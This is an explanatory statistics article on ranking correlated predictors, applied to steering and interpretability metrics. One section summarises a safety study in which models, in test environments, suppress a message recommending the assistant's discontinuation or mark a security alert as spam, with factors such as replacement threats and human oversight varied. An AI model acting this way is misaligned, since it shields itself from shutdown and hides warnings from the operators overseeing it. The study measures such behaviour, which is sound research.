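Grömping defends the equal split because the data contain no information about which of two perfectly correlated predictors matters more. This is a good argument for giving A and its copy equal values, but it doesn't address how either compares with C. The pair's total is still 0.36, although readers have to add the two values to see it.

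Chang and Chen also prove that general dominance has no built-in bias toward any predictor. Averaged over all possible outcomes, each of $p$ predictors receives $1/p$ of the explained variance. This is consistent with the example because the average includes many outcomes that would rarely occur with real metrics. It gives outcomes that follow the tiny difference between two near-copies the same weight as outcomes that follow what they have in common. Two versions of a metric would normally predict steerability through what they share, and they would then split the credit.

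The standard remedy is to group the metrics and enter each group as a unit. A and its copy then receive 0.36 together, and C receives 0.25. *Predictive Factors of Kinematics in Traumatic Brain Injury from Head Impacts* (2021) grouped many features of head movement into a few factors, then used dominance analysis to compare how well the factors predicted strain in the brain. Grouping also saves computation. *A Primer on Dominance Analysis* gives the example of 20 predictors, with five measuring health and six measuring wealth. Treating each set as a unit reduces the number of regressions from more than a million to 2,047.

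However, the ranking can depend on how the metrics are grouped. Fisher and silhouette clearly belong together, but supervised stability also measures how well the classes separate, and putting all three in one group would leave nothing to compare. Researchers should group metrics by what they are meant to measure, and fix the groups before looking at the outcome. Grouping also can't identify the best metric within a group, because it compares only whole groups.

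### Credit for metrics with no signal or no effect of their own

A pure suppressor, which has no correlation with the outcome, still receives a positive value. In the earlier example of classical suppression, A alone explains 0.36 of the variance, B alone explains nothing, and the two together explain everything, so

$$D_A = \frac{0.36 + 1.00}{2} = 0.68, \qquad D_B = \frac{0 + 0.64}{2} = 0.32$$

The conditional averages show that B adds nothing to the prediction when it enters first and 0.64 when it enters last, after A. This makes 0.32 a very misleading measure of the strength of B's relation with steerability, but a measure of predictive usefulness should count the improvement B makes when A is available. Most metrics contribute less as others enter, so a contribution that grows is a sign of suppression.

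This behaviour can be an advantage in variable selection. *Variable Selection Using Relative Importance Rankings* (Chang and Chen, 2025) found in simulations that general dominance and related measures ranked predictors more accurately than plain correlations did, especially when suppression had weakened some useful predictors' correlations with the outcome.

Grouping metrics by what they measure doesn't usually remove a suppressor's credit. A suppressor measures something different from the metric it helps, so it would normally be in a group of its own.

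Dominance analysis also gives credit to a redundant metric. Suppose B correlates with steerability at 0.48, exactly what its overlap with A implies. B's coefficient is then zero and it explains no variance beyond what A explains, but its general dominance is 0.115, about a third of the total explained variance. The economist Barry Feldman objected that a predictor with a coefficient of zero should receive no credit, and designed an alternative, proportional marginal variance decomposition (PMVD), that always gives it none. PMVD also averages over the orders in which predictors can enter the regression, but gives more weight to orders in which the predictors that add little to the others come last.

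Grömping argues that whether B should get a share depends on the causes. If B raises A and A raises steerability, then B influences steerability, and it would be wrong to give it nothing. If A causes B instead, zero seems right. A regression can't distinguish between the two, so Grömping sees the more even split of general dominance as a sensible precaution. Feldman's rule makes more sense for someone who only wants to predict, since B is useless once A is available. However, in Grömping's simulations with four predictors, the rule's estimates generally varied more between samples than those of general dominance when the predictors correlated positively, as versions of an interpretability metric usually do.

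### A rule for sharing is not a cause

With two metrics, general dominance gives each metric the variance that it alone explains plus half of the variance common to both. In the running example, A adds 0.218 to the variance explained by B, B adds 0.018 to the variance explained by A, and the remaining 0.142 is common to both. *Developments and applications of Shapley effects to reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis* (2021) calls this equal split of the common part an equitable distribution. It treats both metrics the same way, but the data provide no evidence that half of the common part belongs to B.

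Other rules also divide the full 0.378:

| Rule | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient times correlation | 0.467 | −0.089 |
| General dominance | 0.289 | 0.089 |
| PMVD | 0.349 | 0.029 |

Grömping rejects the first rule because a negative share of variance makes no sense. The other two give non-negative shares that add up correctly, but B's share is three times as large under one as under the other. All three rank A first. Grömping notes that general dominance and PMVD often agree on the ranking, so comparing the two is a useful way to check whether a conclusion depends on the rule.

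Simulations can't easily show which rule is right. Whittaker, Fouladi and Williams (2002), in *Determining Predictor Importance In Multiple Regression Under Varied Correlational And Distributional Conditions*, tested how often eight methods identified the dominant predictor, and found that Budescu's and Johnson's did better than the methods in common use. But such a test requires a definition of the truly dominant predictor, and people disagree about that definition when predictors correlate.

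No rule of this kind can show what would happen if somebody changed a metric. General dominance depends only on the correlations. The three causal accounts described earlier all fit the same correlations, so B's value is 0.089 in all of them, even though raising B has a different effect in each.

Grömping suggests that where no agreed causal theory exists, predictors with large shares are natural candidates for an intervention. This is a reasonable way to choose what to test first. But in the account where unmeasured properties of the concepts drive everything, A has by far the larger share and changing it would have no effect. Grömping also warns that an intervention may alter the correlations among the predictors, in which case the shares would no longer apply. For example, choosing more uniform prompts could raise the signal-to-noise ratio of a steering vector and also change how closely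 it tracks mean alignment.

Some statisticians doubt that relative importance is worth measuring. Andrew Ehrenberg argued this in a 1990 article, *The Unimportance of Relative Importance*. A researcher who shares the doubt can still use commonality analysis, which relies on the same regressions but doesn't divide the common part among the predictors. The head-injury study used it alongside dominance analysis. It reports what each predictor adds to all the others and what the predictors explain in common. In the example, A adds 0.218, B adds 0.018, and the common part is 0.142. The number of parts grows as fast as the number of regressions, so the method becomes unwieldy beyond four or five metrics unless the researcher groups them first.

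## How can metrics be compared by prediction instead of coefficients?

Collinearity can make a regression's coefficients unstable while its predictions stay accurate. It therefore makes sense to compare metrics by how well they predict cases that played no part in the fitting. The usual method is cross-validation. In its five-fold version, a researcher splits the cases into five parts, fits the regression on four of them, predicts the outcome in the fifth, and repeats this until every case has a prediction. A comparison of metrics needs three kinds of held-out score:

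- the score of each metric alone
- the score of all the metrics together
- the score of all the metrics but one, for each metric in turn

The score can be R-squared or the Spearman correlation between predicted and actual outcomes.

The held-out cases should be new in the same way as the cases the researcher wants to predict. Holding out concepts is enough to predict which concepts steer well in a given model. To predict results for new models, the researcher should hold out whole model families, because a random split would put closely related models in both the fitting and held-out sets. The researcher should also use only the fitting cases to make choices such as which version of a metric to use, or the score will be too optimistic.

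### What drop-one tests miss

In the earlier example, A explains 0.36 of the variance in steerability, an independent metric C explains 0.25, and the researcher also includes an exact copy of A.

| Metric | R-squared alone | Loss when removed |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.36 | 0 |
| Copy of A | 0.36 | 0 |
| C | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Removing A and its copy together would lose 0.36, more than removing C, even though only C appears to matter when metrics are removed one at a time. The scores of the single metrics instead overstate the total. They add up to 0.97, although the three metrics together explain only 0.61, because the sum includes A's contribution twice.

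Metrics that are nearly copies of each other behave in much the same way. In the earlier case with 35 models and two metrics that correlate at 0.95, A alone explains 0.78 of the variance and B alone explains 0.76. Removing A from the regression on both lowers the explained variance by 0.035, and removing B lowers it by 0.009. B's small contribution can disappear on held-out models, because each extra coefficient adds estimation error. With five-fold cross-validation, which leaves 28 models for fitting, and normally distributed metrics, the expected held-out error is almost identical with and without B.

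Researchers should therefore report the single-metric scores and the losses, and also remove suspected near-copies as a group. A metric with a high score alone and a small loss is useful but redundant. A low score alone and a large loss are a sign of suppression. In *Interpreting Multiple Linear Regression*, Nathans, Oswald and Nimon (2012) similarly advise using several measures of importance because the rankings often differ. They sort these measures by whether they consider a predictor alone, alongside all the others or alongside some of them.

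### Predicting the side effects of steering

Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, compared families of metrics this way. The cases are 300 sparse autoencoder features from each of four language models. Each feature has an encoder vector, which detects it in the activations, and a decoder vector, which writes it back. Duan steered by adding the decoder vector at a fixed strength in texts where the feature was strongly active, texts where it was weak or inactive, and random texts.

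The study has two main kinds of outcome, stability and collateral spread. Stability measures whether steering changes the model's next-word scores in the same direction across texts. It is the average absolute cosine between the change in each text and the mean change. Collateral spread counts the features in a later layer that move by more than a small threshold.

Duan computed all the predictors before steering and scored them with ridge regression and five-fold cross-validation. The table gives the Spearman correlations between predicted and measured stability in GPT-2-small.

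| Predictors | What they measure | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Co-activation | Which other features are active at the same time | 0.031 |
| Frequency | How often the feature is active | 0.118 |
| Activation magnitude | How strongly it is active | 0.248 |
| Direct logit effect | What the decoder vector does to the word scores if it goes straight to the output layer | 0.324 |
| Geometry | Lengths of the two vectors, the angle between them, and how close other decoder vectors lie | 0.516 |
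| Everything except activation magnitude | | 0.552 |
| Everything | | 0.563 |

The families clearly overlap. Activation magnitude alone scores 0.248, but removing it lowers the full score by only 0.011, which could easily be noise with 300 features. All the other families together add only 0.047 to geometry's score.

Someone who can compute only one family for GPT-2-small should therefore choose geometry, and would lose little without the others. This doesn't show that geometry is indispensable, because Duan does not report the score of all the other families combined. That score could also be around 0.55 if they contain the same information in another form, or closer to the direct logit effect's 0.324 if they don't.

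The geometry family also combines different metrics. Duan describes crowding, the closeness of other decoder vectors, as the leading predictor in GPT-2-small, but it scores only 0.361 on its own. The decoder vectors in that autoencoder all have the same length, so the rest of the geometry family's score probably comes from the encoder vector's length and its angle to the decoder vector.

The best family of metrics changes with the model and the outcome. For collateral spread in Pythia-70M, the direct logit effect alone scores 0.588, the same as all families combined, while geometry scores 0.087. In Gemma 2 2B, no family predicts absolute stability well, and all families combined score 0.004. Duan fitted a new regression for each model, so the results show that the procedure can work for new features of a model already studied, but not that a regression fitted on one model would work on another.

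#### Controlling for the size of the effect

A predictor might do well only because it correlates with how strongly a feature affects the output. To test for this, Duan linearly regressed stability on effect magnitude and the feature's natural activation, then repeated the analysis using the residuals.

| Model | Predictors | Stability | Stability after the control |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-small | Geometry | 0.516 | 0.367 |
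| GPT-2-small | Everything except activation magnitude | 0.552 | 0.555 |
| Pythia-70M | Geometry | 0.389 | 0.499 |
| Pythia-70M | Everything except activation magnitude | 0.590 | 0.490 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Geometry | 0.291 | 0.111 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Everything except activation magnitude | 0.358 | 0.290 |

In GPT-2-small, the control lowers geometry's score by over a quarter but doesn't lower the wider set's. The gap between them grows from 0.04 to 0.19, so geometry is no longer nearly sufficient, and the other families must contain information about stability that has little to do with effect size. In Pythia, by contrast, geometry alone does as well as the wider set after the control.

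Geometry's drop in Llama is likely due to the decoder vectors there differing in length. Adding a longer vector perturbs the model more, and vector length correlates with effect magnitude at 0.73, so geometry partly measures the size of Duan's perturbation.

Duan adjusted the outcome but not the predictors, which is not quite the same as holding effect magnitude fixed. That would require adjusting the predictors, by the Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem. Adjusting only the outcome understates the contribution of any predictor that correlates with the controls, so geometry may retain more than 0.367 suggests.

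The choice of score also affects the comparison. With every predictor included, the Spearman correlation for GPT-2-small after the control is 0.585, the highest of any set, but the held-out R-squared is −91.8. The average absolute error is only about twice that of the set without activation magnitude. A prediction that was off by roughly 11 for a single feature, when the quantity normally varies by less than 0.1, would explain both the R-squared and the average error. Such an error barely affects a ranking, but it would be a serious problem for anyone who needed the predicted value.

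Duan then used the rankings to choose features and steered them in new texts. In GPT-2-small, the highest-ranked features had an average stability of 0.610, compared with 0.538 for the lowest-ranked, and they also had less collateral spread relative to the size of their effect. In Llama, only collateral spread improved significantly. This tests usefulness more directly than a correlation does, but the gains are modest.

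### Predicting how much steering a feature needs

Khan and colleagues used three metrics to predict the strength at which a feature raises refusals by ten percentage points: the nearest-neighbour metric, the 50-neighbour average, and how strongly a feature's activity correlates with that of other features. The correlation metric was of little use, partly because many features never became active on the 99 prompts used to compute it. In the strongest condition, 59 of the 75 features never did.

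The next table shows the two neighbour metrics' correlations beside the drop-one results. The correlations cover only features that reached the threshold. In the table, 16K and 65K are the approximate numbers of features in the autoencoder.

| Gemma 2 condition | Correlation, nearest | Correlation, 50-neighbour | R-squared, all three | Without nearest | Without 50-neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
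| 2B, layer 20, 16K | −0.299 | −0.288 | 0.068 | 0.075 | 0.054 |
| 2B, layer 22, 16K | −0.425 | −0.512 | 0.047 | 0.109 | −0.045 |
| 2B, layer 20, 65K | −0.404 | −0.435 | −0.005 | 0.022 | −0.048 |
| 9B, layer 20, 16K | −0.490 | −0.546 | 0.025 | 0.053 | −0.028 |
| 9B, layer 36, 16K | −0.409 | −0.327 | −0.698 | −0.742 | −0.607 |

In the first four conditions, the drop-one tests favour the 50-neighbour average, since removing it lowers the score and removing the nearest-neighbour metric raises it. In the last condition, both the correlations and the drop-one tests favour the nearest-neighbour metric. However, only 54 features reached the threshold there, and the regression predicts far worse than the mean does, so its drop-one results are weak evidence.

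The average isn't clearly the better predictor outside Gemma 2. Khan and colleagues report no drop-one tests for Llama 3.1 8B, where the nearest neighbour has the stronger correlation at layer 15 (−0.266 against −0.188) and the average does at layer 23 (−0.220 against −0.163). Among the Qwen3 8B features that reached the threshold, neither metric correlates with the strength required to reach it.

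The two metrics are also nearly the same by construction, since the nearest neighbour is one of the 50. Removing both would show how much they contribute together. This test would work better with a held-out rank correlation than with R-squared, which is close to zero even with all three metrics. Khan and colleagues attribute the low R-squared to the coarse grid of strengths they tried. That may be part of the reason, but a coarse grid also affects rank correlations, and a correlation of −0.546 would normally correspond to an R-squared of about 0.3 if the relation were linear. Extreme values or very small test sets may also have contributed.

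Features with close neighbours need less steering, but in Duan's GPT-2-small results, crowding correlates at 0.466 with the number of later features that move. These findings may not imply a trade-off, because Duan steered every feature at the same strength. If a crowded feature reaches the desired behaviour at a lower strength, its side effects at that strength could be no worse than an isolated feature's. Khan and colleagues leave this question to future work.

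### Removing what the steering vectors share

A predictor's held-out score can come almost entirely from one component that all the cases share. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) steered three models towards 47 to 52 behaviours each, and a judge model scored the answers for 67 behaviours. They tested the common assumption that steering one behaviour affects another more when their steering vectors are similar. They held out each behaviour in turn, both as the steered behaviour and as the measured one.

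They tried several versions of cosine similarity. The best on the Gemma models was whitened similarity, which rescales the activations so that directions that ordinarily vary a lot don't dominate. The best on Qwen was plain cosine. They also recomputed each version after removing the leading component that the steering vectors share. The table shows held-out R-squared.

| Version of cosine similarity | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
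|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.061 | 0.009 | 0.194 |
| Plain, component removed | 0.056 | 0.231 | 0.029 |
| Best | 0.215 | 0.232 | 0.194 |
| Best, component removed | 0.005 | 0.032 | 0.029 |

The best version loses nearly all its predictive power in every model when the shared component is removed, so it contains little information specific to a pair of behaviours beyond that component. But on Gemma 3 12B, removing the component from the plain cosine raises its score from 0.009 to 0.231. There the component acts more like the noise that a suppressor variable removes, and subtracting it reveals a relation. The best scores are somewhat inflated because Ong and colleagues chose the best version for each model after seeing the results.

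Cosine similarity also gives the same value whichever of the two behaviours a researcher steers, so no adjustment to it can distinguish the two effects. Among pairs where both effects were significant, 18 to 26 per cent had effects with opposite signs.

Ong and colleagues' forecaster instead estimates how a steering vector will change the activations a few layers later, then applies a probe for each behaviour to that change. It learns both steps from unsteered text. For behaviours it had not seen steered, its predictions had average Spearman correlations of 0.35 to 0.39 with the measured side effects, compared with 0.14 to 0.28 for the plain cosine. It also passed a similar test, in which removing each measured behaviour's average response lowered its score only from 0.221 to 0.187 on Gemma 3 4B and from 0.267 to 0.256 on Qwen, with all 67 behaviours included.

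Whether to remove a shared component depends on what the prediction is for. A list of the behaviours that usually respond most to steering was better than the forecaster at finding the largest side effects. Between 42 and 54 per cent of the list's top five were among the largest tenth of measured effects, compared with 25 to 34 per cent for the forecaster. Compiling the list requires earlier steering experiments, but someone who already has them would lose useful information by removing the average.

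### Structure coefficients and commonality analysis

Two older methods make the same comparison within a fitted regression. A structure coefficient is the correlation between a metric and the regression's predicted values. Nathans and colleagues give a formula that needs only the metric's correlation with the outcome and the square root of R-squared:

$$\text{structure coefficient} = \frac{r}{R}$$

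In the running example, A and B correlate with steerability at 0.60 and 0.40, and R is √0.378, or 0.615. The structure coefficients are 0.98 for A and 0.65 for B. Squaring them gives the share of the regression's explained variance that each metric accounts for alone, which is 95 per cent for A and 42 per cent for B. These shares add up to more than 100 per cent because the metrics overlap.

B's structure coefficient of 0.65 is a reason not to dismiss B as a predictor, despite its regression coefficient of −0.22. *Investigating bias in squared regression structure coefficients* gives a rule of thumb that a low regression coefficient with a high structure coefficient indicates collinearity, and the reverse indicates suppression. B's pattern looks like collinearity by this rule, and only the coefficients' opposite signs show the suppression.

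Structure coefficients always rank metrics in the same order as their zero-order correlations, since every correlation is divided by the same R. They can also be large in magnitude when a regression explains almost nothing. In the subword test on Whisper's decoder, predictability has a structure coefficient of −0.99, although the regression explains under 2 per cent of the variance.

Commonality analysis, which separates what each metric explains uniquely from what the metrics explain in common, gives A and B unique shares of 0.218 and 0.018. The common share is the sum of what the two explain alone, minus what they explain together:

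$$0.36 + 0.16 - 0.378 = 0.142$$

A metric's unique share is the loss in a drop-one test, and its unique and common shares add up to the score it gets when used alone. B alone explains 0.16, and about nine tenths of that (0.142) is common to A and B. Researchers who report both the drop-one loss and the score alone for two metrics have therefore already reported a commonality analysis.

The common share is negative when the metrics explain more together than the sum of what each explains alone, so it can't be read as an amount of variance. In the earlier example of classical suppression, where B explains nothing alone but raises R-squared from 0.36 to 1, the unique shares are 1.00 and 0.64, and the common share is −0.64.

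Nathans and colleagues say that negative common shares generally indicate suppression. But suppression doesn't always produce a negative common share. The next table keeps the metrics' correlations with the outcome at 0.60 and 0.40 and varies the correlation between the metrics.

| $r_{AB}$ | Unique to A | Unique to B | Common | B's coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.30 | 0.570 | 0.370 | −0.210 | 0.64 |
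| 0.40 | 0.230 | 0.030 | 0.130 | 0.19 |
| 0.80 | 0.218 | 0.018 | 0.142 | −0.22 |
| 0.95 | 0.496 | 0.296 | −0.136 | −1.74 |

At 0.80, B's coefficient has changed sign but the common share is still positive. This can happen because the common share is a net figure, and redundancy can outweigh suppression within it. A researcher who looked only for negative shares would miss this sign flip.

With three or more predictors, the negative shares help locate the suppressor. *Tools to support interpreting multiple regression in the face of multicollinearity* works through a case in which X1, X2 and X3 correlate with the outcome at 0.50, 0 and 0.25. X2 has a unique share of 0.034. The shares common to X1 and X2 (−0.030) and to X2 and X3 (−0.010) are negative, while the share common to X1 and X3 is positive (0.041). Both negative shares involve X2, which identifies it as the suppressor. X2's shares,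 including about 0.006 common to all three predictors, add up to zero, which is the variance X2 explains when it is the only predictor.

Researchers can calculate the same parts from held-out scores. A small negative value may then be only noise, because adding a useless metric can lower a held-out score.

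## What changes when the factors are varied independently?

A researcher who controls the predictors can draw each one's value at random, independently of the others. This avoids most of the problem that dominance analysis, drop-one tests and commonality analysis are used to handle, which is that correlated metrics explain some of the same variance. Any remaining correlation between two predictors is due to chance and is typically about $1/\sqrt{n}$ in size, where $n$ is the number of cases. That is 0.17 for 35 cases and 0.01 for 10,000.

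When each factor is randomized independently, its coefficient in a linear regression hardly depends on which other factors the regression includes. Randomization also rules out common causes, because nothing about a concept or a model can influence a randomly generated value. The coefficient therefore measures the effect of setting the factor, but that effect depends on what happens to the other factors. In one of the earlier causal accounts, metric B raises metric A, and both affect steerability. Randomizing only B and letting A respond would give an effect of +0.40. Randomizing both would cut the link from B to A and give B's direct effect, −0.22, so even a perfect experiment can produce a negative coefficient.

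### Twelve features of a test environment

*Propensity Inference*, a study by the UK AI Security Institute, used this design to investigate why language models act against their operators' wishes. Its predictors are features of the situation, not interpretability metrics, but its outcome is the behaviour of a generating model.

The researchers built 11 test environments. In one, an AI assistant ranks workplace messages for a chief executive and can suppress a message that recommends discontinuing the assistant. In another, an assistant filters email and can mark a security alert as spam. A judge model checked each run for unsanctioned behaviour, meaning actions that violate norms or human intentions. The researchers collected 628,653 runs from 23 models, and about 21 per cent contained such behaviour.

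Up to 12 factors varied in each run. The researchers call six of them strategic because those factors should matter to a model that pursues goals and weighs the consequences of its actions.

| Strategic factor | Values | Non-strategic factor | Values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the prompt gives the AI a goal | 2 | Instructions about avoiding misaligned actions | 5 |
| Whether the humans' goals conflict with the AI's | 2 | Instructions to act independently or consult humans | 5 |
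| Threat to replace or restrict the AI | 3 | Instructions on how to reason | 6 |
| Whether humans will review the AI's actions | 2 | Amount of irrelevant content | 2 |
| Whether the unsanctioned action would work | 2 | Date of the scenario | 8 |
| Claimed privacy of the AI's reasoning | 8 | Name of the tag around the AI's reasoning | 8 |

The researchers drew the values independently and fitted a Bayesian logistic regression, which predicts the logarithm of the odds of unsanctioned behaviour:

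$$\log(\text{odds}) = b_{M,E} + c_1(F_1) + \dots + c_{12}(F_{12})$$

$b_{M,E}$ is a separate baseline for each pair of model $M$ and environment $E$, and $c_i$ assigns a number to each value of factor $F_i$. Exponentiating the difference between two of these numbers gives an odds ratio, and an odds ratio of 2 means the odds double.

The researchers also fitted each group of six factors without the other group, and the coefficients hardly changed.

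### Dividing the credit between two groups

To measure how much strategic factors explain a model's behaviour, the study compares the log-likelihoods of four regressions. Regression A uses only the strategic factors, B only the non-strategic ones, C all 12, and D only the baselines. (These letters come from the study and don't refer to metrics A and B.) Subtracting D's log-likelihood from the other three gives the gains A′, B′ and C′.

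The strategic factors add A′ if they enter first, and C′ − B′ if they enter after the non-strategic factors. Averaging the two and dividing by the total gain gives their share:

$$\frac{1}{C'} \times \frac{A' + (C' - B')}{2} = \frac{A' - B' + C'}{2C'}$$

This is a Shapley value with the two groups as players, the same rule that general dominance applies to single metrics.

Suppose the log-likelihoods are −960 for A, −950 for B, −908 for C and −1,000 for D. The gains are then 40, 50 and 92, and the strategic share is

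$$\frac{40 - 50 + 92}{2 \times 92} = 0.45$$

The strategic factors add 40 when they enter first and 42 when they enter second, so the order makes little difference. If the two groups of factors were correlated, the gains might be 40 for the strategic factors alone, 50 for the other group alone and 70 for both together. The measure would barely change, at 0.43, but the strategic factors would contribute 57 per cent of the total when entering first and 29 per cent when entering second. The 0.43 would therefore depend heavily on the decision to average the two orders.

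The strategic share was slightly more than half overall, and between 30 and 70 per cent for most of the 17 models with enough data. It showed no clear trend as models became more capable. The largest single effects came from goal instructions, goal conflict, instructions about misalignment and instructions about independence. According to UK AISI's summary of the study, *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, the two goal factors each changed the odds by a factor of roughly 1.5. In 92 per cent of the cases where these two factors had a significant effect in a single model and environment, they increased unsanctioned behaviour.

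### What the even split depends on

UK AISI acknowledges that choosing other factors could have produced a different split between the groups, so the split isn't a fixed property of language models, even when the factors are varied independently. For example, the name of the reasoning tag had very small effects. Replacing this factor with another strong instruction would probably have lowered the strategic share, even if the models responded to goals and threats in the same way.

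The share also depends on how often each value appears. For modest effects, the log-likelihood gained from a two-valued factor is roughly proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the proportion of runs with one of the values. The researchers included a goal instruction in 89 per cent of runs because they expected it to elicit more of the rare behaviour they were studying, so $p(1-p)$ was 0.098, compared with 0.25 for an even split. The goal instruction therefore contributed about 40 per cent as much log-likelihood as it would have with the same odds ratio if half the runs had included it.

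A factor's measured effect can also depend on how strongly it was manipulated. Whether the unsanctioned action would work had little effect, which the researchers take as some evidence that consequences don't strongly drive the models' behaviour. But they also say they conveyed this factor more subtly than goal conflict, which often took up several paragraphs, so a more explicit version might have had a larger effect.

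The researchers say that calling a factor strategic is also a judgement, because they couldn't define the term unambiguously and their data don't show how the models made decisions. Goal conflict had an especially large effect on recent Claude models in an environment where a user asks the assistant to send an email opposing a purchase. Many of these models asked the user for clarification instead, which counted as unsanctioned but may have been well-intentioned. When the researchers dropped this environment and three other ambiguous ones, the effects of goal instructions and goal conflict became much smaller in the more capable half of the models, and so did the strategic share.

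The strategic factors also have fewer free coefficients than the non-strategic ones (effectively 13 versus 28), and even useless coefficients tend to raise the log-likelihood a little. The researchers estimate that correcting for this would slightly increase the strategic share.

An average effect can also hide opposite effects in different situations. Political scientists face this problem in conjoint experiments, which show people profiles with randomly chosen attributes. These experiments usually estimate the effect of changing one attribute while the others stay fixed, averaged over the distribution of those others (*Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments*, 2026). *Improving the External Validity of Conjoint Analysis* (De la Cuesta, Egami and Imai, 2022) reanalysed an experiment in which voters chose between invented candidates. When every attribute value was equally likely,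 being a woman lowered support for congressional candidates by only 0.09 percentage points. When the profiles matched the characteristics of real members of Congress, women had a disadvantage as Republicans and an advantage as Democrats.

The regression in *Propensity Inference* has no interaction terms, so each coefficient is an average over the situations sampled. Three quarters of the runs had no oversight. If goal conflict matters more without oversight, its coefficient would be smaller in a sample where more runs had oversight. The researchers tested a few interactions involving whether the action would work, and none were significant.

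The researchers also modified the environments until unsanctioned behaviour appeared, so the results may not carry over to ordinary use. In *Methodology for inferring propensities of LLMs*, one of them calls the design rigid and suggests judging such research by how well it predicts behaviour in held-out environments.

### Odds ratios that change without collinearity

Adding an independent predictor does not change the other coefficients in linear regression, but it can in logistic regression. *Planning a method for covariate adjustment in individually-randomised trials* (2021) gives a small medical example, and the table below applies its counts to 40 imaginary runs of an AI agent. Each cell shows the number of runs with unsanctioned behaviour, then the number without.

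| | No oversight | Oversight | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal conflict | 9, 1 | 5, 5 | 14, 6 |
| No goal conflict | 5, 5 | 1, 9 | 6, 14 |
| Odds ratio for goal conflict | 9 | 9 | 5.4 |

Goal conflict and oversight are uncorrelated, since each combination has ten runs. Yet the odds ratio for goal conflict is 5.4 when the regression omits oversight and 9 when it includes oversight. Both are correct, because 9 is the odds ratio among runs with the same oversight and 5.4 is the odds ratio across all runs. Statisticians call this property of odds ratios noncollapsibility. The difference in probability doesn't have this problem and is 40 percentage points in all three columns.

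The gap between the two odds ratios can be much larger. *Making apples from oranges* (Daniel, Zhang and Farewell, 2020) describes a hypothetical randomized trial in which a treatment multiplies every patient's odds by 10, but baseline odds vary enormously between patients. The odds ratio for the whole group is about 1.6. Most patients are almost certain to have the outcome, or almost certain not to, so multiplying their odds by 10 barely changes their probability.

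Noncollapsibility can't produce a sign flip by itself. *Rothman diagrams* (2023), a paper on causal inference in epidemiology, notes that it moves an odds ratio towards 1 but never past it. Adding independent predictors to a logistic regression therefore tends to make the existing coefficients larger in magnitude without changing their signs, unless the effects themselves differ between situations. In *Propensity Inference*, the coefficients changed so little between the 6-factor and 12-factor fits that the effect of noncollapsibility must be small there.

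Details that the regression omits could still distort comparisons between language models. Suppose goal conflict multiplies the odds by the same amount in two models, but one model's behaviour also depends heavily on omitted details. That model will get the smaller coefficient. In the spam-filter environment, for example, behaviour depended strongly on how theatrical the alert looked, which was not one of the 12 factors. Comparing average predicted probabilities would be a useful check, although the researchers have a good reason for preferring odds ratios, since a change from 1 to 5 per cent is more important than one from 50 to 54.

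### Can a researcher set an internal metric?

A researcher can write goal conflict into a prompt but can't directly set a steering vector's signal-to-noise ratio, which depends on the model's weights and the texts used to compute the vector.

Researchers can change an internal metric by training for it. In *Selectivity considered harmful*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) did this with class selectivity, which measures how much more strongly a unit of an image classifier responds to its favourite class than to the others. Earlier studies had disagreed about whether selective units help a network. Leavitt and Morcos added a term to the training loss that rewarded or penalized selectivity, and trained 20 networks at each strength of that term. Reducing selectivity raised test accuracy by more than 2 per cent in one network, and a 2.5-fold reduction had no effect on accuracy in another. Increasing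 selectivity made every network worse.

They also checked whether the networks had just moved the selectivity from single units to combinations of units, and found that it had fallen there too. The experiment is much better evidence about the effect of selectivity than a correlation across existing networks. However, the penalty may have changed other properties of the networks, so strictly the experiment shows the effect of training with the penalty.

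Separating two metrics this way would require two penalties and networks trained at every combination of their strengths. Some combinations may be impossible when the metrics are computed from some of the same quantities, as the signal-to-noise ratio and mean alignment are. Training that many large language models would also be very expensive.

#### Edits that move other properties

Editing the activations of a trained model takes fewer resources, but the edits usually change other properties too. In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) tested six methods on the language model BERT, using sentences like "the boy with the keys locks the door". Each method was meant to change whether the activations represented the subject ("boy") as singular or plural, without changing this for the nearby noun ("keys"). The table shows scores from 0 to 1 for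 three of the methods in the final layer, each at its best setting.

| Method | What it does | Target changed as intended | Other property left alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Pushes activations to the other side of linear classifiers | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| FGSM | Follows the gradient of a nonlinear probe | 0.89 | 0.40 |
| INLP | Removes the directions that linear classifiers use | 0.33 | 0.78 |

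Stronger edits changed the target property more fully but also disturbed the other property more. Canby and colleagues trained the scoring probes on a subset of sentences in which the two properties were independent, because otherwise a probe for one might have partly detected the other. They scored only one non-target property, so the edits may also have changed unmeasured ones.

Steering has more widespread side effects. Ong and colleagues found that steering one behaviour significantly changed about 22 to 33 others on average, out of 67, whereas random directions had almost no effect. About 64 per cent of the variance in these effects lay along a single direction, mostly a trade-off between elaborate and terse answers. Braun suggests that such side effects occur when a steering direction is entangled with other features.

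These side effects can bring collinearity back. Suppose a researcher has one intervention for metric A and another for metric B, and draws their strengths at random and independently. Each intervention moves its own metric by one unit and the other metric by 0.8. The strengths are uncorrelated, but the metrics themselves now correlate at

$$\frac{0.8 + 0.8}{1 + 0.8^2} = 0.98$$

which is higher than the 0.80 in the running example. With side effects of 0.3 instead of 0.8, the correlation would be 0.55.

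Matching behaviour doesn't show that two interventions changed the same internal property either. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) compared steering with a targeted edit to the directions where a model stores the current state of a step-by-step task. Steering produced the intended next state in 64 per cent of held-out examples, not far below the targeted edit's 80 per cent. But the steering update was more than twice as large as the edit and pointed in a quite different direction (median cosine similarity 0.25). At most 13 per cent of its squared length lay in the directions the edit used.

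Someone who randomizes the strengths of two interventions can regress behaviour on those strengths and interpret the coefficients as the interventions' effects. To attribute these effects to metrics A and B, they also have to measure how far each intervention moved both metrics, and assume that the interventions affected behaviour only through A and B. Even then, side effects of 0.8 would leave the separate effects of A and B poorly estimated.
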